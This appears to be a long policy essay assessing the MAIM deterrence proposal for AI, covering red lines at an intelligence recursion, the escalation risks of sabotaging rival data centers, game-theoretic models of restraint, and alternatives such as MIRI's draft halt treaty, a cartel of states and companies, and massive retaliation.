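American policy on Taiwan benefits from a good red line because China cannot conquer the island without a large military attack, which everyone would notice.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as the red line. The line falls at full autonomy, so AI that only assists human researchers would be acceptable. One advantage of this line is that it forbids the most plausible route to a sudden, decisive lead while leaving most of the AI industry alone. It would also give rivals time to act if a recursion took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

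Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals very little time to respond. They already struggle to see what a laboratory's chips are doing. He adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and that further training or better supporting software can add abilities later. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from stolen documents and secondhand opinions.

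Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could eventually allow earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. That may be true, but they are defending a version of MAIM that does not exist yet.

### Crossing the line a little at a time

A laboratory could approach an intelligence recursion in steps so small that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", as does Abecassis.

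A simple model shows how much a line at full autonomy would let through. Suppose AI systems do their part of the research almost instantly, so that only the human part takes time. Then

speed of research = normal speed ÷ share of the work that humans still do.

If humans still do half the work, research goes twice as fast. If they do a tenth, it goes ten times as fast, even though the laboratory is not yet fully autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues use a tenfold speedup to show how a three-month lead could become overwhelming. Real speedups would be smaller, because experiments would still take time and chips. But progress would still speed up smoothly as the human share shrank, so observers would see no sudden jump. A laboratory could also keep a few people to approve the AI's decisions and claim that humans were in charge.

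By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible in the work that AI programming agents now do. But people still choose most of the research goals and decide which results to trust, and no laboratory has announced a full recursion.

The proposed line, as defined, has not been crossed, but it has become a less useful warning. In 2023, a laboratory where AI wrote nearly all the code would have looked extraordinary. That is now normal, and the period just before a recursion may look much like an ordinary working day at Anthropic or Google. A government that drew the line at AI doing most of the coding would be threatening every leading laboratory, including its own. The more steps rivals accept without protest, the harder it is for them to justify an attack over the next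 one.

A red line based on something measurable would be easier to defend. For example, states could limit the share of a laboratory's chips that run AI systems that do research, or the number of those systems working without human review. But only someone with access to the laboratory's records could check whether it was keeping to these limits.

### The circularity of threats and inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could gain that access by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, instead of relying on spies. Abecassis considers this circular. The threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses the red line, but the state cannot tell whether that has happened without the inspections the threat is meant to obtain.

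He sees one way around this problem, which is to threaten something the state can already find, such as a harmless AI project or property unrelated to AI. That would be blackmail, and states have good reason to resist it. The state would also need to check carefully anything the rival revealed under pressure.

The loop may not be completely closed, because espionage gives states some information to begin with. The commenter defending MAIM suggests that a state could threaten any project that tries to build a large underground data center. Satellites would have a reasonable chance of spotting the construction. The threatening state could then offer to leave the site alone in return for inspections. This might work once or twice against large, conspicuous sites, but it would not help with a recursion in a data center that was already running, where the chips might serve customers one week and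 do research the next.

### Can a red line be vague on purpose?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines, because it depends on whether the rival believes that going further would be risky. They say states can influence that belief through deliberate ambiguity and regular talks. They accept that a line can be too vague. A threat to respond to "AGI", for example, would be nearly useless because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI.

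One of their examples is the law, where a word like "reasonable" guides behavior well enough even though nobody has defined it exactly. But courts decide disputes over what is reasonable, and people learn from the decisions. No court would rule on whether a laboratory's research had become too autonomous, so the two governments would each decide for themselves, probably in secret.

They also point out that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. This is weak evidence because other countries may have had no reason to black out the United States in peacetime, whereas an AI laboratory always has strong commercial reasons to automate its research.

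American ambiguity over Taiwan also differs from the ambiguity in MAIM. Washington leaves its response uncertain, but everyone knows what an invasion is. With a recursion, the triggering event itself is unclear. A laboratory might think it was well short of a recursion when its rival decided that one had begun.

One clear advantage of a vague limit is that laboratories can't safely go right up to it. If a government announced that humans must do at least a tenth of the research, laboratories would have an incentive to cut the human share to exactly a tenth.

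*AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States have a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. The policy is meant to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, but a state could use the same arrangement for MAIM. Officials would at least have agreed on what would trigger a response, and they could tell the rival government more in private than they told the public.

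### Would rivals be able and willing to act?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are currently easy to disrupt, although the evidence so far suggests that sabotage would slow a determined project without ending it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that attacking a data center does not stop algorithms and chip design from improving elsewhere. As these improvements accumulate, a project may no longer need a large data center to go beyond today's frontier. They conclude that MAIM could buy time but not hold AI back permanently, which is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja claim for it.

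Better security could make the threat more dangerous to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large projects to use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. If those repairs made cyberattacks and covert sabotage impractical, missiles might be the only means of enforcement left.

A state may also have the means to attack but be unwilling to use them. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data center as outrageous. By attacking, China would risk war to stop something that American companies do openly. Its leaders might decide that a possible American superintelligence, some years away, was less dangerous than war.

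Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do. They observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that intelligence agencies need little persuasion, because their job already includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing attacks on it. This supports the idea that states will prepare for sabotage, but a president or party leader would still have to order the attack and consider how the other side might respond.

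The American threat of a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks is awkward for MAIM here. Hendrycks and Khoja cite it as proof that ambiguous threats can deter, but Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear posture review as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project. If the threat works as well as Hendrycks and Khoja say, it could deter sabotage of an American bid for superintelligence as well as attacks on a power grid.

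Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy built on this idea, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them, and conceal how far they had progressed. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination between the two sides. MAIM's defender in the comments agrees that such a promise is a plausible option, and calls it "effective hardening" because it protects a data center without physically reinforcing it. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a much milder version, in which the United States would commit to measures such as sanctions if a foreign state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Even this version is meant to discourage maiming attacks, so it would be hard to reconcile with accepting them as legitimate.

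### Why the builder might carry on regardless

Even a credible threat may not deter a state from continuing its AI program, because the state would lose the program whether it gave in or not. Rehman and colleagues argue that stopping voluntarily would be about as bad for a state as having a rival destroy its program. If so, the state has little to lose by continuing.

The point is easier to assess with some arithmetic. Suppose a project costs C and would be worth G if it succeeded, and rivals have a probability q of stopping it. If failure costs the builder only its investment, going ahead is worthwhile whenever

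(1 − q) × G > C.

If an AI project's success would be worth 100 times what the project costs, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to make the project not worth attempting. Nothing short of a large war looks that reliable. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial toward punishment. If being caught also brought a punishment as large as the value of success, sabotage would need to succeed only about half the time. But punishment on that scale means attacking things unrelated to AI, which carries a much greater risk of war.

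MAIM does not require a state to give up AI altogether, and Rehman and colleagues' objection would apply best if it did. A state that avoids a recursion can keep its chatbots, its programming tools and the income from them. If it attempts a recursion and a rival wrecks its main data centers, it may lose those as well. That risk works like a punishment and makes restraint more attractive. If the ordinary AI business were also worth 100 times the cost of the project, the required success rate would again fall to about half.

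This answer is a problem for MAIM because it implies that precise sabotage, which would spoil only the recursion and leave the rest of the builder's business intact, would deter less than a blunt attack on the whole data center. The mild, narrowly aimed measures at the bottom of the ladder are the safest to use, but they give a determined builder the least reason to stop. The answer also depends on rivals leaving alone projects that comply. If rivals might mistake an ordinary data center for one running a recursion and attack it, complying offers less protection.

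Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues mainly by lowering the standard MAIM has to meet. They say it would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because protecting the project would cost that state money, threats tied to a recursion might push it toward safer methods, and ignoring repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing and exposing a race that deterrence has failed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response.

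Whether they are right depends partly on leaders' attitudes to risk. Abecassis accepts that a cautious government might abandon a project with a high chance of failure even if the expected gain was positive. But the stakes could also make leaders take risks they would normally refuse, especially if they suspected that their rival was continuing in secret. Private companies also do most AI development, and a government might let them continue simply because it feared that interfering would lose it the race.

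Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that the main decision-makers "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work." An American president who had never heard of the idea, or thought China was bluffing, would not be deterred by it. Neither government has shown much sign of believing in it. According to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he sees a large prize and intends to take it. They do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, but that seems to be its own choice rather than a response to American threats. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain the danger to each other through ongoing talks. If talks failed, they would rely on early acts of sabotage to communicate it, and MAIM would then begin with the kind of attack it is meant to make unnecessary.

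## How limited measures can escalate

A state that sabotages a rival's training run as a warning can't decide alone how far the conflict will go, because the rival chooses how to respond, often without knowing what happened or why.

### Five ways to a larger conflict

Leaders may escalate deliberately. Suppose China corrupts an American laboratory's training run, and the laboratory restarts from an earlier checkpoint. China then disables the site's cooling, and the laboratory moves its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend this kind of gradual escalation as a way to show willingness to go further. It ends well if the rival gives in, and Delaney lists among MAIM's premises that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. But American leaders may also expect China to back down. If each government thinks the other will stop first, China may follow the attack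 on the cooling system with a missile strike.

Retaliation can escalate a conflict even when the victim tries to respond in proportion. Suppose China destroyed Colossus 2, which holds 3% to 4% of American AI compute. If the United States destroyed the same amount of compute in return, China would lose more than half of what it had at the end of 2025. Beijing would see that as an attempt to end its AI industry, even if Washington called it an equal response.

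A government may also misread what the other side is doing. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state could mistake cyber espionage for a cyberattack. An American agency may need much the same access to a Chinese laboratory's systems to read its training logs as to ruin a training run, so a security team that found the foreign code would have to guess its purpose. Past conflicts don't help much in judging whether a sudden failure at several data centers is a limited warning or the start of a war. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* notes that Russia launched cyberattacks before it invaded Ukraine, whereas Israel seems to have waited nearly a week after bombing Iran in June 2025 before launching a major cyberattack.

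Some measures spread beyond their target. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) lists malware such as WannaCry and NotPetya that hit thousands of organizations. Code written to stop the cooling at one AI site could reach hospitals that use the same control software. The target may also have other users. The American military runs some intelligence work on Amazon's cloud, so an attack meant only to delay a new model could, if it hit a shared data center, disable military tools during a crisis. The Pentagon might conclude that an attack on its forces had begun.

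Finally, a government that expects to lose its chance to act may attack before it is sure. Acton calls this "use-'em-before-you-lose-'em" pressure on nuclear forces. In an AI race, a state might believe that its rival was weeks from a successful intelligence recursion, or was about to fix the flaw that made sabotage possible. The second fear is more reasonable when AI can find flaws quickly. Some late attacks in the "Intelligence Rising" games had this kind of motive.

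### A game of restraint and sabotage

Two governments may sabotage each other even when both would be better off with restraint. Suppose each chooses restraint or sabotage without knowing the other's choice. In the illustrative numbers below, higher is better and the American result comes first.

| | China: restraint | China: sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: restraint** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
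| **United States: sabotage** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from restraint. Sabotage is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 2, when each would have gotten 4 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

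Restraint can last if the governments play many rounds. Suppose each holds back until the other sabotages, and then sabotages in every later round. Let w be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one, so that if w is 0.6, a gain next round counts for 60% as much as the same gain now. Permanent restraint is worth 4 ÷ (1 − w). A government that sabotages gets 5 once and 2 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if

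4 ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 5 + 2w ÷ (1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/3. Even fairly impatient governments could meet that condition.

A decisive breakthrough would end the game and remove the chance to punish a saboteur. If the chance of a breakthrough in each round is h, the weight on the next round falls from w to w × (1 − h). A round lasts as long as it takes to detect sabotage and respond. Suppose that takes a year, w is 0.6, and the chance of a breakthrough is 5% each month. Then h is about 46%, the weight falls to 0.32, and sabotage becomes the better choice. Faster detection would shorten the rounds and make restraint easier to sustain.

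Restraint also requires fairly reliable detection. If the victim catches sabotage with probability d in each round, restraint requires 2 × d × w ≥ 1 − w. A government with a weight of 0.5 will hold back only if it expects its rival to catch at least half of its attempts.

False alarms are also a problem, because training runs fail without sabotage too. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that either government mistakes an ordinary failure for an attack, restraint has only a 36% chance of lasting five years. Restraint would survive some of these mistakes under a more forgiving rule, but that rule would also reduce the penalty for real sabotage.

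### What changes the game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the race between the United States and China in a similar way. In the single-round version of the model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

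In the simple game, repetition helps because every round starts with the same payoffs. In a technology race, repetition has the opposite effect because an early lead may make later rounds easier to win, so a government that holds back now could lose much more than one round.

Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what its developers intend. An earlier RAND paper shows how large such a risk has to be. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Reaching AGI first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance x of finishing first. If either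 country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Acceleration is the dominant choice when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, which makes the left side 12. If c is 5, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does. If c is 20, each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it, but would accelerate if it expected the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need a way to verify each other's restraint.

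In their repeated version, if c is 5, a higher chance that AGI will arrive soon makes restraint harder, as in the sabotage game. If c is 20, it makes restraint easier, because a country that accelerates is more likely to bring on the disaster itself. So governments could become more or less restrained as AGI approaches, depending on whether they are more afraid of losing the race or of losing control. This is a good reason not to assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also rejects that description.

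### Do cyberattacks tend to escalate?

Cyberattacks have rarely led to anything worse. Healey and Singh find that conflict within cyberspace has steadily intensified but has not yet spread beyond it. They attribute this partly to fear of retaliation and partly to most cyberattacks being reversible and nonlethal. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can even give leaders a way out of a crisis by letting them respond without military force.

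A survey experiment with 800 people supports the same conclusion. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% wanted an escalatory offensive response.

This record may be a weak guide to an AI race. Healey and Singh point out that the major cyber powers have generally not settled their disputes by war since the Cold War, so the record may reflect calmer times. The data are also poor. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) observes that researchers rarely measure escalation with transparent, reproducible rules. And few past cyberattacks threatened a program that the victim considered essential to its survival, as a government might consider its frontier AI project.

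Hiding who is responsible may not prevent escalation either. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack in Somalia with four American and eight Somali casualties. In different versions of the scenario, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and used either a cyberattack or weapons. The cadets were more likely to escalate after the more deniable attacks, but chose milder responses to them.

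The scoring may explain part of this result. Sukin and Hedgecock counted an armed response to a cyberattack as escalation, but an open armed attack by the Iranian army was already at the top of their scale, which left the cadets little room to escalate. Still, the finding is a useful warning to a state planning covert sabotage that its victim may well respond more severely, even if the response stays far short of war.

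Confidence in one's own cyber weapons may be more dangerous than fear of being hacked. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in which some teams had a way to hack the other side's nuclear systems or knew that their own were vulnerable. The greater danger came from players who trusted their cyber weapons, because they attacked the other side's forces more aggressively. Fear of being hacked did not immediately push players toward using nuclear weapons first. By analogy, a government that is sure it can shut down a rival's data centers may be more willing to start a confrontation than one that doubts it.

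### Do people treat physical force as different in kind?

Some research describes cyberspace as a "firebreak", meaning that governments answer cyberattacks with other cyberattacks and the conflict goes no further. Sukin and Hedgecock found that cadets were often willing to escalate beyond cyberspace. They also cite a study of political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, in which an action's visibility affected how intense people thought it was. A missile strike may therefore seem more serious than a cyberattack that does the same damage, partly because it is more visible.

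Shandler (2026), in *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs*, found that people regard even minor cyberattacks as forceful enough to fulfill a leader's threat to use force. An American president under pressure to avenge a sabotaged training run might therefore satisfy voters with a small cyberattack instead of a bombing. But the same attitude could make voters angrier if they learned that another country had carried out a cyberattack on theirs.

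Leaders also seem to respond similarly to threats whether they are planning a cyberattack or a conventional one. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes Tantalus, a wargame that 1,090 people played in 394 games. Players chose an action, received any threats from the others, and could then change their minds before acting. This let the researchers see attacks that a threat had prevented, which real events almost never reveal. Threats were about as likely to stop a cyberattack as a conventional one, but players facing a cyberattack made them far less often.

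In the game, threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at changing a player's plans. MAIM would rely mostly on cyber sabotage to deter a bid for dominance, so a government might have to threaten something more frightening to be taken seriously.

### A nuclear response to a cyberattack

The United States has deliberately left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Its 2010 and 2018 nuclear posture reviews both limited the use of nuclear weapons to "extreme circumstances". The 2018 review defined these to include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on American, allied or partner civilians or infrastructure, according to the Arms Control Association. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Pentagon had added only one sentence to the earlier policy. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, replied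 that it was two sentences and that they were unprecedented.

This policy supports Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American AI project, but mainly for very destructive attacks. C4ISRNET's *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) reported that Pentagon official Robert Soofer agreed a debilitating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response in the right context, such as an attack that caused thousands of American casualties in a city. His colleague Greg Weaver said the review was not meant to widen the circumstances for nuclear use.

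A corrupted training run is nowhere near that level. An attack on a data center's power supply could get much closer if the damage spread to the surrounding grid and people died. China would have to judge beforehand how far the damage might spread and how Washington would react. That uncertainty probably favors small, covert attacks over large ones.

### Would an announced ladder reduce misreading?

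Hendrycks and Khoja expect an announced ladder to reduce misreading and make the race more stable. A government whose data center suddenly lost its cooling could recognize the failure as a limited warning and would know what it was expected to stop doing.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that MAIM would make the race less stable. They predict that each side would watch the other's AI development almost obsessively, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which rested on each side's ability to retaliate, because MAIM would require both sides to stay constantly ready to attack first.

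The two arguments are mainly about different mistakes. An announced ladder can help a victim understand what an attack means, but it does not help the attacker judge whether the rival's project was dangerous. Suppose intelligence agencies assess 1,000 projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. If they recognize 90% of the real bids and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless projects, they will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A ladder would make the first response to a false alarm milder, but it could also make leaders more willing to act on weak evidence, because the first step would seem safe.

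Rivals can also learn from a ladder where a threshold is without becoming reluctant to cross it. A presentation from the Hoover Institution (2020) similarly distinguishes a threshold's location from its strength. Publishing the ladder might even weaken some thresholds, because a leader who had announced missile strikes as the next step would look weak if he stopped at a cyberattack.

Researchers could test these claims by adapting the design of Tantalus. Half the groups, chosen at random, would agree on a ladder before play. Some data centers would fail by accident, and some suspicious projects would turn out to be harmless. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the groups with a ladder should retaliate less often after accidents and stop at milder measures. If the RAND paper is right, those groups should attack earlier and hit more harmless projects. Both could happen, in which case the total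 damage would matter more than the number of attacks.

A simpler test would be to ask American and Chinese officials separately to rank the same 20 incidents by severity. If they disagreed about whether stealing a model was worse than disabling a data center's cooling system, their governments would have to agree on a ranking before publishing an escalation ladder could prevent misreading.

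## Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Several critics of MAIM agree that an AI race could lead to war but doubt that threats of sabotage would prevent it. Some would make AI projects so hard to destroy that attacking them is pointless. Others would halt the most dangerous work by agreement, or deter attacks by promising severe punishment. Many of their proposals use the same measures as MAIM, such as spying, chip controls and missile strikes, but for different purposes.

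### Making an attack not worth trying

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's projects, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its own society more resilient. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. The United States would protect its AI industry and prepare its infrastructure and public for attacks and accidents involving AI. It would also keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

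Mazarr doesn't expect the promise to settle much by itself, because the two governments trust each other too little. He sees it as a basis for further steps, such as cooperating against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The strategy would still include monitoring but give up preventive sabotage and strikes. Mazarr does not say whether export controls would break the promise, and Beijing could reasonably argue that a chip ban is an attack on its AI progress.

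Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, also relies on resilience. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, partly by developing ways to counter the weapons that rivals build with AI. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

Both strategies would make American projects harder to stop, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider destabilizing. Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 units from an American project, and attacking it would bring a separate loss of 50. While the data centers are exposed, an attack has an 80% chance of success and would prevent a loss of 80 on average. The rival can wait for better intelligence, because the data centers will be just as exposed next year. But if it sees crews starting to bury them and expects its chance of success to fall to 20%, it has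 to attack soon or give up the option. If the rival expected to lose only 20 from the project, an attack would never be worthwhile, and hardening would do no harm.

Mazarr expects the smaller loss because he thinks superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and reach different fields at different times, so neither side will gain a complete advantage. He accepts that leaders could become more desperate if a single decisive threshold appeared. His plan also conflicts with itself, because each side would try to learn everything about the other's AI while hiding parts of its own.

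### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes three approaches to keeping a rival from attacking a country's AI projects.

Under "protect and preempt", a country makes attacks likely to fail, for example by keeping spare data centers in allied countries. It must pay for this protection whether or not anyone attacks, and one remaining weak point may undo much of the benefit. The country can also destroy a rival's means of attack before the rival uses them, but this could start the war the country is trying to prevent.

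Under "threaten and respond", a country promises to retaliate, perhaps by striking military bases after an attack on its data centers. Threats are cheaper than protection, but they only work if the rival believes them. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter an attack, since a country losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own data centers to destroy the leader's. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous may ignore the threat.

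Under "reassure and reward", a country makes peace more attractive, for example by letting American and Chinese companies exchange technology. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation. Rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, so monthly chip deliveries would work better than one large shipment.

These approaches can conflict. A government can't bury its data centers and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology with the rival may make it less suspicious but more powerful. Mueller favors measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better tools for tracing cyberattacks. He also advises Washington not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, because an insecure rival might believe the exaggeration.

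### A halt with inspectors

MIRI wants the United States and China to agree to stop the AI race. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement, and its *Summary* (2026) explains the draft article by article. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁵. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to move to a monitored site.

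If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about seven hours. Small clusters can therefore stay in private hands, but inspectors have to watch the large ones constantly.

The draft also restricts research on better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could, after three years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations today. Members would ban research that greatly reduces the compute needed, interview researchers to check compliance, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

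An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. If a member refused to cooperate, the others could respond in steps:

1. A member raises a concern. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself.
2. The council can order a challenge inspection if every council member agrees. The accused state then has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search vehicles leaving it.
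3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows the rules.

To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. The draft acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions. It suggests joint off-switches as one way to make leaving harder.

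Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition that former enemies form against a common threat. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an international halt and high when states threaten sabotage. These judgments come from people who favor a halt, and the low rating depends on the major powers joining.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty might need little enforcement, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to restrain leaders who understood how dangerous the race was for everyone. That is plausible for leaders who prefer mutual restraint to winning, but the treaty would also have to restrain leaders who thought the danger exaggerated and so were more tempted to cheat. The July 2026 version of MIRI's draft still says that the political will for an agreement does not exist.

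### A cartel of states and companies

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that nuclear-style inspections can work for AI. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they point out that inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's military forces. But inspecting AI systems could expose military and commercial secrets, because militaries and businesses use much the same technology.

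One proposed alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, or run them on special chips and separate networks. They would audit one another and withhold technology from outsiders who did not follow the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might similarly accept the cartel's rules to win government contracts.

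The cartel could make ordinary military competition easier to monitor, but it would do little about an intelligence recursion in a civilian laboratory. A state could also leave the watermark off a secret weapon, so members would still need some intrusive checks. Vaynman and Volpe assume that reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its adversaries. They accept that if this assumption is wrong, the temptation to cheat could make any agreement impossible.

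### Promising massive retaliation

The United States could instead reject the idea that its AI projects are legitimate targets, and adopt the strategy of massive retaliation, hardening and secrecy that Wildeford and Delaney describe. This would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which the United States would give up by accepting MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, and warn that an AI race could end in a loss of control, a third world war or both.

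Their objection that attacks would be hard to trace applies more strongly here than to MAIM, because this strategy depends on retaliation. If American officials were 70% sure that China had ruined a training run, retaliating would carry a 30% chance of punishing the wrong country. China might also doubt that Washington would risk a major war over one failed run. And secrecy could make a harmless project look like a bid for dominance.

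### When inspectors leave and compute doubles

Suppose the United States and China have been inspecting each other's largest data centers. China then turns the inspectors away, and over the next nine months its compute rises from two million to four million H100-equivalents. China might be preparing an intelligence recursion or expanding its cloud services after a dispute over spying. The growth alone is weak evidence, because it only matches the recent pace of world chip sales.

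Only MIRI's draft sets out a procedure for a refusal like this. The other rows are inferences from what each proposal recommends.

| Approach | First response | If China still refuses | Last resort | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient Equilibrium | Ask for an explanation and gather more intelligence | Disperse and defend American AI, and invest to keep pace | Retaliate if China attacks | Cannot stop a project close to a decisive lead |
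| AGI Rideout | Assess what weapons the extra compute might produce | Protect American AI and build defenses against those weapons | Use those defenses if China attacks | Defenses may come too late |
| Mueller's three approaches | Offer rewards for readmitting inspectors | Add protection and warn against attacks | Strike first if a Chinese attack seems near | Made to prevent attacks on American AI, not to limit Chinese AI |
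| MIRI's halt | Demand an explanation within five days, then an inspection | Impose sanctions | Cyber sabotage, then military strikes | China can block council decisions |
| The cartel | Demand an audit of military systems | Withhold technology and contracts | Expel China | China can use its own chips, and the new AI may be civilian |
| Massive retaliation | Repeat the threat, and hide and harden American projects | Continue the race | Massive retaliation if China attacks | Leaves China's project alone and adds to the danger of the race |

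Under MAIM, the United States would probably warn China privately, then move from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes. MAIM and MIRI's halt both include a way to stop the Chinese project by force. The other approaches mostly leave the project running and try to limit the consequences. That may satisfy a government that fears domination and trusts its own defenses, but it does little for one that fears China will lose control of its AI.

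MIRI's procedure would start as soon as China refused the inspectors, long before its compute had doubled. If the council agreed immediately, inspectors could return in about six days. But China sits on the council and could veto the inspection. It would also have enough chips to exceed the training limit within hours, so even six days could be too long.

The United States could still take Protective Actions without China's approval, because the council reviews them only afterward. This is close to MAIM, with the advantage that China would have agreed beforehand on what could justify an attack. China would also have promised not to retaliate, but the United States could hardly count on that promise if China had just broken the agreement.

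The treaty and the cartel would both work better against a smaller country with no seat on the council and no chip industry. The United States and China could together order an inspection that the country could not veto. If it still refused, they could stop its chip imports, and it would struggle to double its compute again.
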